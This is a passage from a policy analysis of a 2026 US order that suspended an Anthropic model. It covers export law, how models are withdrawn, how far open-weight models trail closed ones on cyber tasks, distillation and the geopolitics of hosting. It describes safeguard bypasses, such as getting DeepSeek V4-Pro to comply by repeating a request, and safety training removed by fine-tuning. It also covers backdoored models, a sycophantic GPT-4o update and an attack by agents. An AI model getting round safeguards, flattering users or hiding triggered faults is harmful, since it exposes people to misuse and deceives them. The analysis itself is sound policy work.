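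Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, found the legal framework plausible on its face. The later Harvard essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat a chat as a release. The essay's view is more persuasive. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology, and it would have had little reason to do so if existing law already covered that use.

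The law fits model weights much better, because anyone who receives them has the technology itself. But a control on a hosted model's weights would mainly affect foreign employees with access to the files, perhaps including some of the researchers needed to repair a flaw. It would not affect ordinary users, who never receive the weights.

The Biden administration had tried to control weights openly. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 added the weights of the most capable closed models to the control list but exempted weights that developers had already published. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, which it said stifled innovation. The Harvard essay treats the rule as gone, but Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describes the control on weights as "currently not enforced", and the export-control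 specialist Chris McGuire gave a similar account to ChinaTalk. Even if the department had enforced the control, it would have governed transfers of weights, so it probably would not have stopped anyone from chatting with Fable 5.

### A lawsuit without a ruling

Legion's lawsuit could have settled some of these questions. According to Rasser's summary, Legion mainly argued that the order went beyond the powers granted by any law that could support it. Legion also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to clearly authorise decisions of great economic or political importance. That doctrine had been central to the case in which the Supreme Court struck down the administration's emergency tariffs in February.

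No judge ruled on the argument. Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July, in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, that Legion dropped its claims after the government lifted the order. The Commerce Department can therefore use the same legal theory again. A company that receives the next letter will have to comply immediately, and if the department also lifts that order within a few weeks, the courts may again have no time to decide whether it was lawful.

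Anthropic was better placed to sue than any customer because it had received the letter and knew what officials had told it, but it never joined the case. It was already fighting the government in court over a separate Pentagon ban and was preparing to sell shares to the public, which Bove notes would be harder during an open conflict with the administration. On the day Legion sued, Anthropic said it was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter. Anthropic's customers had also lost the model but had no part in the negotiations.

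### Other ways to withdraw a model

A developer can withdraw a model without a government order. OpenAI released the update that made GPT-4o flatter its users on 25 April 2025, began to reverse it on 28 April and needed about a day to finish. Users hardly lost any service, because the previous version took over. OpenAI could act quickly and precisely because it controlled the model and did not have to persuade anyone. It also made the original mistake alone, releasing the update because users in its trials liked it, even though some of its expert testers had felt that it behaved slightly oddly. If OpenAI had decided to keep the update, nobody outside the company could easily have forced it to withdraw it.

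The EU has a slower power to compel withdrawal. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk that an evaluation has shown to be serious, or restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The Commission may first discuss the problem with the developer. If the developer offers to fix it, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the case. The developer normally has at least ten working days to respond before a measure takes effect, but in an emergency the Commission can act sooner and hear the developer afterwards.

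Under Article 93 the Commission "requests" these measures, but a developer that ignores a request risks the same maximum fine under Article 101 as one that refuses an evaluation. For a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, that would be €600 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its answer. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce the fine.

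This procedure would have given Anthropic the reasons, hearing and appeal it lacked in June. It might also have left a dangerous model online for weeks. With a hosted model, the Commission could at least choose a narrow measure, such as blocking one type of request, and the host could apply it to every user in the EU.

A developer has far less control over the withdrawal of an open-weight model. In April 2024 a team at Microsoft published the weights of the language model WizardLM-2, then took them down within about a day after realising that it had skipped a required test for toxic output. By then other people had downloaded and reposted the files, as the licence allowed. A government order to Microsoft would not have removed those copies either.

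### The defence of acting first

These cases support the claim that central hosting makes withdrawal effective. In June, one letter to one company stopped two models worldwide the same evening. The government had good reasons to want this ability. A public consultation about a flaw might show attackers where to look, and restoring a model after a false alarm is easier than undoing a successful attack on a hospital or bank.

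Suppose that each day without a model costs its users $20 million, and that the attack officials fear would cost $10 billion. A one-day shutdown is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of the attack by at least 0.2 percentage points, but an 18-day shutdown has to lower it by at least 3.6 points. These invented figures show why officials can reasonably suspend a model for a day or two on weak evidence but need much stronger evidence to keep it offline.

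The June order is harder to defend by this standard. It had no end date, so the government did not have to produce better evidence over time. The shutdown also could do little to reduce the danger if attackers could get the same help from other models. Jassy had warned about the whole industry, but the administration reportedly had no plans for similar controls on comparable models. Its request that OpenAI release GPT-5.6 in stages suggests it was worried about more than one company. But it made that request before release, whereas it imposed the ban on Anthropic three days after release.

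The form of the order also fit the problem poorly. Export law controls who receives an item and where it goes, so Lutnick's letter sorted people by nationality. The reported danger came from particular requests, which an American criminal could make as easily as a foreign one. Anthropic eventually addressed the danger by training a filter that sends those requests to an older model. A temporary order to block more cybersecurity requests on Fable 5 would have left programmers, translators and students with a working product while the two sides examined the evidence.

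The difficulty arose partly because the government had few other tools. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that Trump had cancelled a Biden-era order directing the Commerce Department to collect developers' safety test results. His own order of 2 June 2026 made review voluntary. Kessler told the July hearing that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow that voluntary process. This may encourage cooperation, but companies still can't tell what would lead the bureau to use them.

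In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, who once ran US export controls, warns that too little control lets adversaries acquire dangerous technology, while too much costs American companies the revenue they need for their next products and encourages foreign customers to look elsewhere, as several European politicians promptly urged. He also doubts that any technical fix for a model is permanent. If he is right, the government will face this decision again and would be better off with more than one possible response.

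### Graduated orders

Rasser proposes matching the restriction to the danger. A new agency, built on CAISI, would check reported flaws and choose among four levels of response.

| What the agency finds | What it could require |
|---|---|
| A narrow jailbreak | A repair and monitoring |
| A moderate increase in the risk of misuse | Conditions on use, narrower access and more detailed logs |
| A high-risk capability whose safeguards users can bypass | Temporary restrictions, controlled access and a required fix |
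| An acute threat to national security | An emergency order and a classified review |

In an emergency, the agency would have 72 hours to judge whether the reported flaw was real, and could then issue a temporary order. It would need independent confirmation and a written decision within 30 days. The order would lapse if the agency missed a deadline, and the company could challenge it in court. Rasser concedes that nobody can fully evaluate a frontier model in three days, but says the agency would only have to check one specific claim, using results it already had from testing the model before release.

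Most of these levels would be useful only for hosted models, because they require changing the service after release. They also depend on agreement about what makes a flaw serious. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners that scores a jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how much effort an attacker needs to use it and how easily others could find it. The first criterion would have mattered most in June, since Anthropic's main defence was that other models could do the same. A government could adopt these criteria, but it should do the scoring itself, because the companies drafting the scale sell the models or have invested in companies that do.

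A graduated system would not necessarily have brought Fable 5 back sooner. If officials had classed the flaw as an acute threat, Rasser's 30-day limit would have allowed a longer shutdown than the actual 18 days. The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders could last 45 days. But the government would have had to explain its reasons in writing, consider a narrower measure and defend the order before a judge.

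The proposal also needs an evaluator that companies and courts can trust. CAISI has about 30 staff and has received roughly $30 million since 2024, according to Rasser, who cites an estimate that a properly equipped centre would need about $84 million a year. The Commerce Secretary, who signed the June order, can dismiss its leaders at will. Rasser would give the new agency's leaders fixed terms and protect its budget, so that they could tell a secretary that a reported danger was exaggerated without risking their jobs.

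## How much do open-weight models weaken the case for central hosting?

The June order cut off access to Fable 5 for users everywhere, but no such order could cut off access to a model that people run on their own machines. While officials were discussing how to bring Fable 5 back, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, was winning praise in Silicon Valley. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 could match models like Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at agent work.

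If anyone can soon download a similar model, control over the hosted one only delays access to its capabilities. But even a few months' delay may help a great deal if defenders use the time. The case for central hosting therefore depends on how long the delay is and whether anything can lengthen it.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took that day's best open-weight model and found the most recent date when the best model of any kind was not clearly better. On average, that date was four months earlier. Epoch had found a three-month gap for January 2023 to October 2025, so the gap has not been steadily closing.

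The result depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from resampled data, and treated an open-weight model as level with an older one if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. This rule is generous, and the gap grows to six months if the open-weight model must have the higher estimated score.

Even an estimate of six months may understate the lag. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones, and that closed developers don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private tests may make Chinese models look weaker than they are, because testers often run them through outside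 hosting companies, which may serve them badly.

A model's cyber capability matters more for this argument than its general score. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute tested models on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and on longer attacks against simulated networks. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. In the network attacks it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. For most of 2025 the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months.

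The institute gives less weight to the network results, which come from only a few simulations. It also warns that its figures don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April. A newer estimate, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, put Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier on cyber tasks in October, which suggests that the gap has at least not vanished. Epoch used different tests, so its estimate does not show that the gap has widened.

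Lyptus Research estimated that open-weight models trail closed ones by about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. It also estimated that the length of cyber task a model can complete, measured by how long a human would need, doubles every 5.7 months. If both estimates are right, the best open-weight model can handle tasks about half as long as the best closed one can.

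For ordinary work, the lag between open-weight models and the frontier hardly matters. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) points out that most corporate tasks don't need the most capable model. In July, the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hundreds of AI systems, were all Chinese and open-weight. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had made Anthropic rich. If Anthropic bans a user for writing spam, that user therefore has plenty of alternatives. Central hosting gives real control only over capabilities that are new to the latest models.

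### What Kimi K3 could do

The Beijing company Moonshot AI released a hosted version of Kimi K3 to the public on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the hosted version first and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July.

One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's computer. Kimi K3 achieved this for none of the flaws, while the most capable closed models averaged 20.

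The other test, a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 machines, has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models finished in six and seven.

UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack a small, weakly defended network on its own if someone directed it and gave it a way in. Their simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The model also made only ten attempts, too few to establish a success rate, which could plausibly lie anywhere from under 1 per cent to over 40 per cent. But an attacker with many possible targets does not need a high rate. If each attempt had a one in ten chance of success, ten independent attempts would have a 65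 per cent chance of at least one success.

The testers switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities, but the public versions have them on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. For a criminal, the practical gap between Kimi K3 and the closed models is therefore smaller than the gap in their scores, because the more capable closed models will often refuse to help.

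TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot later published the weights under a custom licence. The hosted stage was due to last at most 11 days, and neither agency that reported the weak safeguards had any power over Moonshot, a Beijing company.

### What a few months can buy

The voluntary American review gives officials up to 30 days with a new model before its public release. If a similar open-weight model will appear a fixed time after the developer finishes the hosted one, with or without the review, then the review uses up some of the time defenders could use to prepare.

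| Time until a similar open-weight model appears | Share used by a 30-day review | Time left for defenders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | All of it | None |
| 4 months | 25% | About 92 days |
| 7 months | 14% | About 183 days |
| 14 months | 7% | About 396 days |
| Developers stop publishing weights | No fixed share | Until a theft, a successful imitation or a change of policy |

The 14-month row uses the longest gap Epoch AI has found between American and Chinese models since 2023. The average gap was seven months and the shortest was four. A 30-day review is workable with a four-month gap, but if the gap fell to one month, the review would end just as an equivalent open-weight model arrived. Officials would then have to test faster or let defenders use the model during the review.

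The table is too pessimistic if competitors need to study the hosted model before they can match it. In that case they can't start until it is released, so reviewing it beforehand doesn't put defenders at a disadvantage.

A software company could use the hosted model to find flaws in its own code, fix them and send the fixes to customers within 92 days. A hospital with old equipment may need much longer. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that the immediate problem may be that AI finds flaws faster than organisations can fix them. They also note that known AI-run campaigns have mostly exploited familiar weaknesses, such as default passwords and unpatched software, so organisations could begin the most useful work today without any advanced model.

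Publishing a security fix can help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. Epoch reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Companies that find flaws with a hosted model therefore also need to deliver the fixes quickly.

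Central hosting delays the spread of new capabilities with each new model, which gives its supporters a good reply to the criticism that any one delay is temporary. As long as the gap lasts, defenders with access to the best hosted models can stay four to seven months ahead of attackers who rely on open-weight ones. That lead depends on defenders having access. Organisations that were using Mythos 5 for defence lost it for two weeks under the June order, or about a ninth of a four-month lead.

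The lead would last much longer if developers stopped publishing weights, and some have become more selective. Meta built its reputation in AI on the open Llama models but did not release the weights of Muse Spark, its new model in April 2026. Alibaba offers some of its Qwen models only as hosted services. But the Chinese government seems to want openness to continue. In ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, commentators read a speech by President Xi Jinping as strong support for keeping models open. How long American hosts keep exclusive control of a capability therefore depends partly on Chinese policy.

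Existing copies would remain usable after such a change. Because developers lose control of published models, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* concludes that warning thresholds should trigger earlier for models that developers plan to publish. Z.ai wrote the framework with the social enterprise Concordia AI. Z.ai's own GLM-5.2 was among the recent open-weight models that UK AISI tested, and UK AISI found that the models' safeguards barely got in the way.

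### Distillation

Open-weight developers have kept within months of the frontier with far less computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined. One possible explanation is distillation.

To distil a hosted model, a developer writes or generates a large number of questions, collects the model's answers and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The hosted model's developer has already paid for the experiments that taught the model to solve a hard programming task, and the model's answers show the finished method. The weights never leave the server, so even perfect weight security would not prevent distillation.

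Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 false accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could produce. A host that looks at each account separately could miss such a campaign, so it has to find signs that the accounts are connected.

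These figures measure how much the developers collected, not how much they learned from it. If answers averaged 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words), 16 million of them would contain 32 billion tokens. Developers first train large models on trillions of tokens, so the answers could not replace that stage. They could be very valuable later, when developers teach a model to write code or use tools, because a small set of excellent examples can have a large effect at that point.

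To measure the effect of training on Claude's answers, someone would have to train the same model with and without them. Only the accused developers could do this with their own models and data. Anthropic also has an interest in attributing its competitors' success to copying. Skilled researchers and more efficient training may explain much of that success.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation as a possible reason for Kimi K3's weak performance on exploits. If a hosted model refuses to write attack code, its answers contain no attack code for another model to learn from. A model trained on those answers could then become good at ordinary programming while remaining worse at building exploits. The results are only suggestive, though, because the same pattern would appear if Moonshot had worked less on security tasks.

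If distillation explains much of the catching up, hosts can lengthen their lead by checking customers' identities and linking suspicious accounts. They could also offer their most dangerous capabilities only to known organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. If distillation explains little, these measures will inconvenience customers without slowing competitors much.

### How much risk does one more open model add?

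Someone who wants to publish a model's weights can argue that people could do the same harm without the model. Sayash Kapoor and others proposed in 2024 that the debate should focus on marginal risk, which Zhang defines as how much a model increases risk beyond what is already possible. For cyberattacks, an assessor would ask what attackers can do with existing tools, how well current defences work, and how much more attackers could do with the new model.

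Under this test, hosting is still safer in the earlier licensing example, but by much less. Open release there had 24 times the expected harm of hosting because misuse could continue for two years instead of one month. If another developer will publish a similar model in four months anyway, publishing this one adds only four months of misuse, and the ratio falls to four. With a gap of seven months, it falls to seven.

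Closed developers use the same reasoning, as Anthropic did when it defended Fable 5 in June.

A new open-weight model may add a lot compared with a search engine and almost nothing compared with last month's open-weight release, so the choice of baseline can decide the result of an assessment. Zhang notes that assessors struggle to agree on baselines. For example, when OpenAI tested its open-weight gpt-oss-120b on practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below a frontier closed OpenAI model, but other leading open-weight models scored about as well. According to Zhang, OpenAI's researchers concluded that a release could add new biological capabilities, but OpenAI published the weights.

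A deeper problem is that several developers may each correctly say that a competitor is about to publish something similar, so their own release adds little under the test. If they all publish on that basis, a capability becomes permanently available even though no single release looked dangerous. The test helps decide whether one developer's restraint would achieve anything, but it is a poor guide for a government that could restrain several developers at once, or negotiate with another government that could.

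Marginal risk also depends on the type of harm. UK AISI measured only cyber capabilities and warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities. Anthropic said in February that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" with weapons of mass destruction. By June, GLM-5.2 had matched Opus 4.6 on short cyber tasks, but this does not establish that it could match Opus 4.6 in biology.

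### Should governments restrict open weights?

In 2024 the US telecommunications agency NTIA found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights. It recommended that the government build the ability to monitor them and to act as capabilities grew, according to Toh and Jain. The evidence is stronger now that one open-weight model has completed a simulated network attack and another has produced working attacks on a widely used browser. Yet The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary review covers certain closed models and apparently no open ones. The government could still withdraw a closed model after a mistake, but not an open one.

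The companies' positions largely follow their commercial interests. Toh and Jain list Anthropic and OpenAI as favouring closed frontier models, and Nvidia, Meta and Hugging Face as favouring open ones. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, also defends open models on security grounds. His company used GLM-5.2 to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents, and he told The Next Web that a system that stops one attack can help fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a group that assesses AI risks, considers this overstated. He argues that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week while a hospital cannot, and that developers should not publish dangerous capabilities.

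Both are probably right, but about different defenders. A company with its own security engineers gains a lot from a capable model that it can run privately and that won't refuse to read attack code, while a hospital gains little until a supplier builds the model into a product it can install. The first months after a release are therefore likely to be the most dangerous for organisations with few technical staff.

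The most capable open-weight models are now Chinese, which limits what Western governments can do. The US government could forbid American companies to use or host them, but Chinese developers could still publish them and criminals could still download them. Such a ban would mainly deprive law-abiding users of cheap models. It would also make open weights less reliable as insurance against a foreign cut-off, and Woodward and Rogoyski already call that insurance more "politically exposed" than people assume.

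A narrower ban makes sense for a different danger, that someone has deliberately hidden a fault in a model so that it appears only under certain conditions. Casper and colleagues warn that long supply chains make this easier. A government can reasonably keep models it does not trust out of power stations and military networks. This protects those systems, but it does nothing about an attacker who uses the model elsewhere.

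### Overseeing the companies in between

Governments have more influence over the companies that distribute and run open-weight models, because few people can run the largest ones themselves. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to four bits each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, more than eight Nvidia H200 chips can hold in memory. Two sets of eight chips would cost over $500,000, based on the earlier estimate of $256,000 per set. Most users will go to a hosting company instead, and regulators can ask that company to do much of what Anthropic or OpenAI does.

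A company that hosts an open-weight model for customers receives every prompt they send. The law could require it to identify customers who use the strongest models, run cybersecurity filters and report serious misuse. These duties could depend on the model's capability rather than on who trained it, so a company running Kimi K3 would have similar obligations to one running an equally capable closed model. This would also remove the advantage careless hosts now have from saving money on filters and investigators.

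A cloud company that rents out bare machines sees only who pays, how many chips they use and for how long. It would have to inspect the customer's private work to learn what people are asking a model, and doing that routinely would remove the privacy that leads many hospitals and banks to choose open weights. The company could still verify the identity of anyone renting enough chips to run a frontier model, and cut off a customer after a credible report of an attack.

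Download sites can refuse to host versions of a model modified for crime, warn users about known faults, and require an account before a download. But one approved user can pass the file to others, so these sites are better at removing openly criminal versions than at limiting who can get a popular model.

Attackers can look for a host that keeps no records, or one in a country with no such rules. Low prices make this easy. UK AISI estimated that one full attempt at its simulated network attack would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for Opus 4.6. Attackers with enough money can buy their own chips. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* predicts that well-resourced groups will be the main source of misuse with the largest open-weight models, and oversight of hosts is least able to stop these groups.

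For other wrongdoers, such oversight could still add a useful delay. Epoch estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a home computer's graphics card match the frontier within a year. If reputable hosts enforced their rules and careless ones were hard to find, a person with little money might wait nearly a year for a capability now available after four to seven months. This figure is rough because Epoch's estimate concerns general performance and may not hold for cyberattacks.

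### Protection inside the weights

Safeguards built into a model need no host to enforce them. The simplest is training the model to refuse harmful requests, but this training is easy to remove. Fine-tuning can also weaken it by accident. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* cites research in which fine-tuning on common, harmless data weakened a model's safety behaviour. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of UK AISI's tasks, the testers got it to comply by repeating the request a few times, without retraining it.

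Leaving dangerous material out of the original training data is more durable. Casper and colleagues explain that models acquire most of their knowledge during original training, and that this knowledge is hard to remove afterwards. One research team filtered its data in several steps, using less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training. The filtering greatly reduced the model's knowledge of topics relevant to biological weapons, but it also removed many harmless documents.

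The results of filtering vary with the subject and the method. A filter that OpenAI's researchers tried for gpt-oss did not work well. Filtering also seems to do little against simple tendencies, such as producing insults, that a model can pick up from almost any text. A developer may not discover that a filter failed until after a long and expensive training run, and then has to choose between repeating the run and publishing the model anyway.

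Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering training data can prevent a model from learning to hack. A model learns to attack software from much of the same material it needs to learn to write and repair software, so removing that material could make it useless to programmers. Developers therefore have a promising way to publish models with little knowledge of biological weapons, but no comparable method for cyberattacks, where the measured gap between open and closed models is only four to seven months.

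## What power does hosting give the country where the host is based?

Geographic leverage is the power a state gains over foreign users because the host falls under its law. As long as hosted models stay four to seven months ahead of downloadable ones in cyber capabilities, anyone who wants the newest capabilities has to use a host, and most of the leading hosts are American. The US government can give those companies orders, and foreign users have no vote on the orders and little chance of appealing them.

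### Cutting users off and watching them

In *Weaponised interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) studied this kind of power before hosted AI, looking at how states exploit global networks such as SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to arrange international transfers. Such networks tend to grow hubs because each new member makes the service more useful to the next. Companies build hubs to save money, but a state with authority over a hub can use it against other countries. It can cut them off, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect, or watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where one guard could observe every inmate.

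To gain power from a hub, a state needs jurisdiction over it, as well as laws and agencies that let the state give the necessary orders. In 2019 Farrell and Newman found that the United States and its allies together had both for bank messaging. For internet communications, the US could make companies hand over information, but it lacked the institutions to demand that they cut other countries off.

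The June 2026 order was a clear case of the chokepoint effect. Anthropic is an American company, so jurisdiction was simple. Lawyers still dispute whether export law covers remote use of a model, but no court stopped the Commerce Department from applying it that way. The US government exercised a power over an online service that it had seemed to lack seven years earlier. Businesses that used the models through the big cloud platforms lost access at the same moment. Buying through a different reseller gave no protection because, as Woodward and Rogoyski explain, the duty to comply fell on the model's supplier.

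A host can also see the information that users send. A payment message shows who paid whom, while a prompt may contain a draft treaty, a bank's source code or a description of an unfixed flaw. American courts can order an American company to hand over records it holds, and under the CLOUD Act of 2018 this includes data it stores abroad. The evidence for this effect is weaker than for the cut-off because it rests on what the law permits and what the logs contain, rather than on an actual event like the June order.

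Customers can protect themselves against surveillance. A host cannot hand over prompts it has not kept, so zero-retention contracts help. Confidential computing goes further and encrypts data so that even the company that owns the machines cannot read it. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found that at least two US cloud companies offered it in data centres in Brazil, India, South Africa and elsewhere, though at a price some customers cannot afford (CNAS 2026). Neither measure prevents a cut-off, so a ministry that uses both could still lose access to the model overnight.

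The comparison with SWIFT is limited because a bank can hardly leave SWIFT on its own while other banks still use it, whereas a company that leaves Claude loses little if others keep using it. Farrell and Newman exclude from their argument goods that many suppliers sell without a shared network. The host country's power over AI users therefore depends mostly on how much better its models are and how long it takes to switch. That power is weak for routine office work, where cheap substitutes exist, and strongest for capabilities that only the latest models have.

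### Where the models and the chips are

About 90 per cent of the computing power for developing and running frontier AI is in the United States and China, according to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government-backed AI projects. The figure draws on an Epoch AI count from June 2025, so the share may have changed. Companies in the same two countries have developed nearly all the top-ranked models.

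The location of the servers matters less than the nationality of the company that runs them. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, notes that US export jurisdiction generally follows the technology and the company. A data centre in Lagos that belongs to an American firm could therefore be subject to a US government order.

A country can also lose access to a hosted model much faster than it would lose the use of imported chips. If the US stopped selling chips to a country, the chips already installed there would keep working for years. But an order telling a model's host to cut off access can take effect the same day, which leaves no time to buy a replacement.

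A government can use this power to bargain as well as to punish. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have given eighteen close allies preferential access to American technology, given countries under arms embargoes almost none, and limited how much computing power the rest could import. The rule's main requirements never took effect, but the US continued to put conditions on access in other ways. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United Arab Emirates accepted US export conditions and limits on cooperation with China in return for a partnership that includes a planned five-gigawatt AI campus.

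Some American strategists want this influence. CNAS (2025) argued that the nation that leads in deploying computing power worldwide will gain leverage over the rules for its use. But other countries have chokepoints too. The Dutch company ASML leads the world in the machines that print advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of those chips. *The Weaponized World Economy* (Farrell and Newman, 2025) describes the United States discovering what it is like when others use such methods against it. Possible retaliation and American developers' growing share of revenue from abroad both give Washington reasons for restraint, but neither stopped the June order.

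### How other governments reacted

France reacted most loudly. President Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. In *The Anthropic episode*, the law scholar Théodore Christakis recounts that Jordan Bardella on the right called the suspension a reminder that AI is a question of national sovereignty, while Jean-Luc Mélenchon on the left spoke of "a digital colony of the U.S."

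Macron met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at the G7 summit in Evian that month. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that the wider meeting between leaders and AI companies did not discuss the order and produced nothing conclusive. The US government lifted the order two weeks later after negotiating with Anthropic. Its conditions mentioned no foreign government, and allied states received no promise about future crises.

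The European Commission had just announced a European Technological Sovereignty Package, which includes support for open-source tools made in the EU and a proposed Cloud and AI Development Act. Proposals of this size take months to prepare, so the order cannot have caused these, but it gave their supporters a very good example. The Act needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states, which usually takes more than a year, so it offers Europe little protection against a cut-off in the near future.

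British users lost the models like everyone else. According to RUSI, a group of companies including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK announced plans to design Britain's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". Calling it "frontier" looks optimistic, because Isambard-AI, the supercomputer at the centre of the UK's public AI programme, draws about 5 megawatts, and Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. They conclude that Britain can buy computing power, expertise and a national model, but must negotiate continued access to American frontier models, which it cannot buy on its own.

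In India, lawyers and executives discussed the order mainly as a business risk. Thomas Vallianeth of the law firm Trilegal told Business Standard that "model access is now a supply-chain risk". He recommended buying models from more than one region, running open-weight models in-house and writing contracts that account for political disruption. Mozammil Ahmad, a Delhi lawyer, saw an opportunity for India to attract customers as a neutral place to build and run AI. India already had more government-backed projects than any other country in the CNAS index, but many followed an AI summit in Delhi in February, four months before the order.

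Few African institutions depended on Fable 5, which had been public for only three days. Yasmine Abdillahi, writing for the Atlantic Council, was more concerned about the next order. She noted that African governments learned of the June order from the news and have less capital, research capacity and infrastructure to fall back on than Europe. She wants them to negotiate as a bloc, through the African Union or regional bodies, because local data centres take years to build and a continental AI industry could take five to ten years. The practical steps so far are small. Ghana and South Africa launched the first computing projects south of the Sahara that CNAS has recorded, and the project at the University of Cape Town has a reported infrastructure grant of about $4.2 million.

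Governments worldwide were already worried and rushing to build national AI before the June order. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 51 new projects in the second half of 2025 and 41 in the first half of 2026, which was nearly over when the order came.

### Restrictions from Beijing and from the companies

Using Chinese models would not remove the risk. Business Standard, citing Reuters, reported in July that Chinese officials had spent a month consulting Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to their most advanced future models. Officials had made no decision and set no timetable.

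Chinese developers continued to publish strong models afterwards. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, and researchers were testing Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 in October, so Beijing had evidently not imposed a general ban by then. It may prefer the influence that comes from wide use of Chinese models, but it could change its mind, for example if someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese targets. A ban would not affect the copies that foreigners already hold, so China could withhold only future models from users of open weights. The United States can also cut off foreign users' access to the hosted models they are using today.

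Companies also exclude countries without a government order. OpenAI began blocking API traffic from unsupported countries, including China, in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies from using Claude if they are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in China or other unsupported countries. The rule applies wherever the customer operates, so it also excludes a Singapore company with a Chinese parent. Anthropic argued that Chinese law could force such companies to share data or help the intelligence services.

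A company's ownership is easier to check than the nationality of every user, because companies have registration papers and shareholders. Honest companies will mostly obey a rule based on ownership, but others can open accounts under false names, as Anthropic says three Chinese developers did to distil Claude. For a law-abiding customer, such a private rule has the same effect as a state order, and usually no court will hear a complaint about foreign policy.

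### Was the order a "kill switch"?

Many European politicians described the order as proof that Washington had a kill switch for Europe's technology. Christakis disagrees, noting that officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model for everyone, including Americans, and that American users then lost it along with Europeans. Anthropic's older models stayed online. A government that wanted to hurt Europe would be unlikely to choose this method.

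He says the focus fell on foreigners because export control was the quickest tool available to stop the model. Export law controls what foreigners receive and gives no obvious power over an American using an American model at home. The main emergency economic law requires the president to declare an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, and the Defense Production Act is better suited to making companies produce things than to making them withdraw something.

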